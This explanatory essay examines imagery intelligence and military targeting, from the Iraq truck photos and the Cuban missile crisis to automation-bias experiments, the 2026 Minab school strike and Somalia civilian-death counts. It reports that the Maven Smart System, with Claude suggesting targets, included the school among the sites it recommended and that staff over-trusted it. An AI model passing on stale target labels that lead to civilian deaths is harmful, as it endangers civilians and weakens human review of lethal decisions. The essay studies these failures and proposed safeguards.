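Better analysis might not have prevented the war. The historian John Prados argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the public campaign came before the intelligence findings. The White House requested a public paper four months before anyone ordered the estimate, which supports his argument. On that view, the images gave the administration a justification for a war it already favoured. A more cautious estimate might still have changed some votes in Congress.

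### Why the reading was right in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the usual example of imagery intelligence at its best, but its interpreters had a much easier question than those studying Iraq. The weapon itself was in the picture, so they only had to identify it. On 14 October an American U-2 photographed western Cuba. The next day interpreters found long, canvas-covered objects on trailers, measured them at about 20 metres, and matched them to a Soviet medium-range missile. They had photographs of such missiles from Moscow parades, as well as technical manuals passed on by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

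The finding also went against what most analysts expected, since the agencies had estimated on 19 September that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. An interpreter has to convince his superiors of a finding they think improbable, whereas the interpretation of the trucks in Iraq met little resistance because it matched what people already believed. Further flights over Cuba then photographed the sites repeatedly and tracked their construction.

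Even so, the photographs had serious limits. Bad weather and fear of losing an aircraft kept U-2s away from the interior of western Cuba for more than five weeks before 14 October, and the lack of pictures hid a real build-up. Analysts also never confirmed that nuclear warheads had reached the island, although the warheads were there. A photograph could not show a warhead inside a bunker, just as it could not show what filled an Iraqi shell.

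### What automated counting would have changed

Nobody has run today's software on the images of 2002, so its effect can only be inferred. The most obvious gain would have been a record of every image, including those without trucks, from which a program could have calculated what share of the images of each depot showed trucks. For Al Musayyib, a well-designed program would have shown that there were too few earlier images to establish a baseline. That would probably have removed the apparent rise in activity, and with it much of the argument that Iraq had enlarged its stockpile in the past year.

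Nobody measured how often this type of tanker appeared at depots where UN inspectors had found only conventional weapons. Software could also have helped with this, by letting an analyst search the archive for every such tanker at all of Iraq's depots. If one had turned up at half of the depots with only conventional weapons, the tanker would have been close to worthless as a sign of chemical weapons.

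Both gains depend on someone asking for them. A program that only counted tankers would have reported more of them every month after March 2002, for the same reason the analysts did. It would have reported them within hours of each image and attached a percentage, which might have made the rise look more scientific. The analysts had about six months between the first sightings and the estimate, and the extra time did not help them. Haste is a greater danger when a team picks targets for a strike, such as the one that hit the girls' school in Minab in 2026.

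The label would have been a worse problem than the count. In 2002 analysts called this truck a decontamination vehicle. A detector trained on their labels would have marked a "decontamination vehicle" at every depot with a similar tanker. It might have given the label a score of 95%, which could have been correct if the score measured only how closely the truck resembled those in the training pictures. Readers would have had no way to tell that the label already included an inference about the truck's use. Labelling it "tanker, Samarra type" would have kept what the image showed separate from what analysts inferred.

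### Rules for analysts since then

In December 2004 Congress passed an intelligence reform law that required the agencies to have a way to ensure that analysts considered alternative explanations. The commission welcomed this but thought formal "red teams", groups assigned to attack a finished judgement, were not enough. It wanted analysts to test each piece of evidence against other explanations from the start.

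In 2007 the director of national intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain when a judgement differs from earlier ones. Under these rules, analysts of the truck images would have had to mention the water truck and explain why the estimated stockpile had grown from up to 100 tons to up to 500.

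The 2015 version also defines "likely" as a chance of 55% to 80% and "unlikely" as 20% to 45%. On that scale, each of the last three steps in the invented chain is "likely", but the whole chain, at 31%, is "unlikely". An analyst could follow the directive at each step and still misstate how likely the conclusion is, because the directive has no rule for combining the probabilities.

The directive also applies only to the agencies. It does not require an official who quotes an assessment in a speech to include its caveats, so it would not have required Powell to mention fire precautions when he showed the Council a bulldozed depot.

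## Do human reviewers catch errors before force is used?

Directive 203 covers what analysts write. Other checks apply when a military staff uses imagery to choose targets. How well these checks work depends on what each reviewer can see and how much time they have to look.

### From an alert to a strike

In American practice, a possible target goes through roughly four checks. An analyst confirms what the object is and who uses it. Intelligence staff may then "vet" the target by testing whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. Lawyers and planners ask whether the law of war and the commander's rules allow the attack, and estimate how many civilians it might kill. Finally, a commander approves or rejects the attack.

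Only the first two checks test the reading of the picture. A lawyer who receives a file labelled "naval base" assesses an attack on a naval base, whether or not the label is right. A long chain of reviewers can therefore catch fewer errors than it seems to. If four people each catch 80% of wrong targets and their mistakes are independent, fewer than two wrong targets in 1,000 get past all of them (0.2^4 = 0.0016). If the last three simply accept the label that the first approved, 200 in 1,000 get past.

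Planners prepare "deliberate" targets such as bases well in advance, sometimes years ahead. "Dynamic" targets appear during an operation, which leaves far less time. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes a dynamic target from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven marked a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

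On this account, the detector correctly detected a vehicle. It couldn't show who was inside, which was what mattered, and the commander presumably had very little time to find out.

Software also puts pressure on deliberate targeting because it speeds up listing targets more than checking them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. If 50 reviewers each worked a 12-hour shift, they could spend an average of 36 minutes of one person's time on each target, for all checks combined. Planners had already studied many of the sites, but that helps only if their work was correct.

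Quick review catches some errors, as it did when novices sorted the software's candidates in the Missouri search for missile sites. But the novices only had to answer an easy question, whether a ring of launch pads was in the picture, and nobody had told them that a candidate was genuine.

### Experiments on trusting the machine

Psychologists divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

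In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students used a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, the students using it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

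Experience with images helps reviewers catch errors, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
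| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the best group made a mistake, such as following bad advice, more than half the time. The group had only five members, so this rate is a rough estimate.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest experiment on a military topic. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

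People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. How much people relied on the advice also depended on how hard the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a half-day course could make a sceptical officer more likely to accept a wrong alert. Many of NGA Maven's users presumably know a little about how it works.

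The people in that survey were members of the public answering online, with no lives at stake. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real in a study of 558 people across two experiments, published later in 2024. Each participant saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and had to decide whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

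Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a simulated baggage search that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of the items they were looking for when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A reviewer who has approved several hundred genuine bases in a row is in much the same position when the software flags a school as a base.

None of these experiments tested targeting staff with real intelligence files. Trained staff may do better, and they can ask for another image or call a colleague. But they also work longer hours under more pressure, and a superior may be waiting for the list. The studies are good evidence that having a person present doesn't guarantee a check, but they can't provide an error rate for a real headquarters.

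### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during classes. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises the fullest public investigation, by a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council. After one missile hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, and a second missile then hit the floor they had gone to. Just Security describes a third strike that probably landed close by.

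The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures inside the base.

There is no agreed death toll.

| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156 | More than 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| Iranian authorities | 168 | At least 110 in a partial count on 3 March |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 182 | 168 |
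| Press reports, high end | At least 175 | Most |

The figure of 182 deaths may come from a misunderstanding. CNN gave the state media figure as 168 children plus 14 adults, while *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press story in Gulf News, gave it as 168 people in all. According to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the Iranian judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives the high-end figure. The Amnesty and UN mission figures differ by only one death and are probably the best available.

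The building had once been part of the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, so publicly available images had shown a school for about nine years before the strike.

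An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had connected that tool to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised by The Decoder. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs both.

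There was another chance to catch the mistake just before the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that reviewers normally check targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can send the target to software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has said publicly whether this was done for Minab. It is also unclear whether Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, had the target vetted. Vetting is optional under American doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

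Cohen reports in a July CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, that senior commanders bypassed warning notices that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that the notices were part of the target-development platform.

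### Old data, hurried people or too much trust in Maven

In March, the *New York Times* reported that a military inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting data. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target lists. Albergotti said AI would be unlikely to make this error, since software can compare many more pictures than a person can, and even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

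In September Bloomberg published an account less favorable to the software, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Focus' *Удар США по школе в Иране* (2026), a Ukrainian magazine's summary, lists wrong intelligence, outdated images and too much trust in Maven as problems. Some CENTCOM staff had expected the system to find outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. That would be an omission error like those of the flight-simulator students, who stopped watching their instruments because they relied on the aid to do it.

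EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software caused the strike.

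The review also cited staff cuts. The Pentagon had reduced the teams that work to limit civilian harm by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the site at Minab. ProPublica reports that the wider civilian-protection programme lost priority when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began emphasising "lethality". Even ten people could not have examined a thousand targets closely in a day, but they might have prioritised buildings beside a base in the middle of a city.

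The two accounts conflict less than their headlines. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) names only AI in its title, but the article lists it as one of several causes. Nothing published suggests that a detector classified an image of the school as military, so Maven's measured accuracy has little bearing on the case. The system appears to have passed on a label that people had not corrected. This made the label look newly checked and may have left less time to check it.

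The Iraqi truck case involved a similar mistake, in which a name that already contained an inference passed from one document to the next. But in Minab, a newer and better interpretation existed and did not reach the people who needed it.

The UN mission found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. Its report to the Human Rights Council (A/HRC/63/61), published on 17 September, also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes quotes a different charge from the mission, making a civilian object the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

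*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators contacted Washington three times and got no reply. They could establish where the missiles were aimed from satellite images, videos, weapon fragments and interviews, but they had no access to the target file. The military could have aimed at the building because it believed the building was a barracks. Whether that belief excuses anyone depends on whether the military took the precautions it could have taken, and Amnesty International concluded that it did not.

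### What the Pentagon has not released

CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, the closest the government has come to an admission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

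A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April. By July, lawmakers had demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections to release it. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had announced no release date.

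After a significant strike, the DIA usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered this review for Minab, which might have helped its planners. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM had locked away the interviews with the people involved, although commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. An American official said the DIA's review had not been ordered because the independent inquiry was meant to replace it and the two could not run at the same time.

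President Trump has said he doubts a conclusive report is possible and has suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

Outsiders don't know the date of the picture that the last reviewer opened, how Maven displayed the entry's age, how many other targets carried the same warning, or whether anyone asked for a comparison. Without these facts, they can't tell how much the software, the database or time pressure was to blame.

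### Should software recheck every old target?

At Minab, comparing an archived image from 2013 with one from 2016 or later would have shown that a building had been walled off from a military compound. The review process did not require that comparison. Reviewers could ask for one if they noticed something odd, but someone who sees only the later image, beside a label reading "Revolutionary Guard", has little reason to question the wall.

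The Decoder reports, citing the *New York Times*, that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall had been up for three years and the play area for at least two, so a newer picture would not have been enough. The useful comparison is between the latest picture and one from when somebody last confirmed the label. A program that compared pictures from 2025 and 2026 would probably have found no change.

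Software could make the comparison if the pictures were sharp. At Minab's latitude, a wall 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 3 metres long at noon in late December, which is about ten pixels at 30-centimetre resolution. In June the noon shadow almost disappears. In free European images with 10-metre pixels, the wall would be very hard to see at any time of year.

Over ten years, however, nearly every site changes. Suppose a list contains 3,000 old targets, 30 of which have since become civilian. The program marks 27 of those, but also 40% of the rest, because they have new roofs, cleared trees or extra sheds.

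| | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Now civilian | 27 | 3 |
| Still military | 1,188 | 1,782 |

Only about 2% of the marked sites are mistakes of the kind the program is meant to find. Checking all 1,215 sites at 20 minutes each would take about 400 hours. Ten analysts could do that in a week in peacetime but not in the night before a war, so the comparison should run continuously, with the 24-hour review as a final check.

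Three civilian sites remain in this example. Images alone cannot reveal a barracks that became a clinic without building work. Checking another kind of source would find some of the remaining sites, and targeting experts have suggested using public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. If maps caught 70% of the civilian sites that the images missed, about one would be left. But a government could enter false schools on public maps to protect its bases, which is one reason for a person to decide each case.

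The step would have to be compulsory. According to CNN, the platform already warned that intelligence was old, and commanders went ahead. If most of the Iranian list was old, most entries probably carried the warning, which made it easy to dismiss. A mark showing that a compound had been divided since the last check would be much more specific, but it would still fail if a commander in a hurry could clear it with one click and no explanation. A better rule would keep a marked target off the strike list until a named person had looked at both pictures and recorded a reason.

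*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, a Yeshiva World article based on a Bloomberg story, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing targets. But Maven cannot correct the master database, so planners will keep seeing the old label until a person updates the entry. No test results for the new functions are public.

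Reviewers might also wrongly treat an unmarked target as cleared. Suppose reviewers working alone catch half of the wrong targets, and the software catches 63%, because 70% of wrong targets involve a visible change and it finds 90% of those changes. If reviewers keep looking as carefully as before, the two together catch about 81% (1 − 0.37 × 0.5). If they rely on the software, the total stays at 63%. That is still better than the 50% reviewers catch alone, so the proposal is worth adopting even on this pessimistic assumption. Most of the remaining benefit would come from showing reviewers the two pictures before the software's result.

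### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Minab is only one case, and counting many strikes could show whether AI makes targeting safer or more dangerous overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November 2026, tried to do this for an early use of Project Maven, using records from Airwars, a non-profit that monitors civilian harm in war. Maven's detectors arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. They searched drone video, not satellite images. The study compares alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts.

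| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 extra deaths, about 35 came from the additional strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The change in the last row could easily be due to chance. If the true share had stayed the same, a gap of about that size, in either direction, would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

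The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump also designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Review was already thin in Africa. A man who had worked on strikes there and in Afghanistan told The Continent that strikes normally had to meet five conditions in Afghanistan and fewer in Africa (*A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*).

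The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign without Maven. No one can separate the strikes that used the software from those that did not, because that information is still classified. The first strikes the United States publicly linked to Maven were in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, according to Airwars. The counts also depend on local reports, which may have become more or less complete.

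Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that it is nearly impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role without disclosure. The narrower claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is fair. The headline of the Intercept version, that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate about the timing but could lead readers to infer that AI caused the rise.

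Airwars could help separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules without using secret records. The rules came nine months before Maven, so Airwars could split its earlier period at March 2017. If strikes and deaths per strike had already jumped by that summer, the rules would be the likelier explanation. If they rose only after December, the case against Maven would be stronger, though changes in who could approve strikes would remain another possible explanation. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to record for every strike whether software found or recommended the target, what the reviewers checked, and what investigators later learned about the dead.
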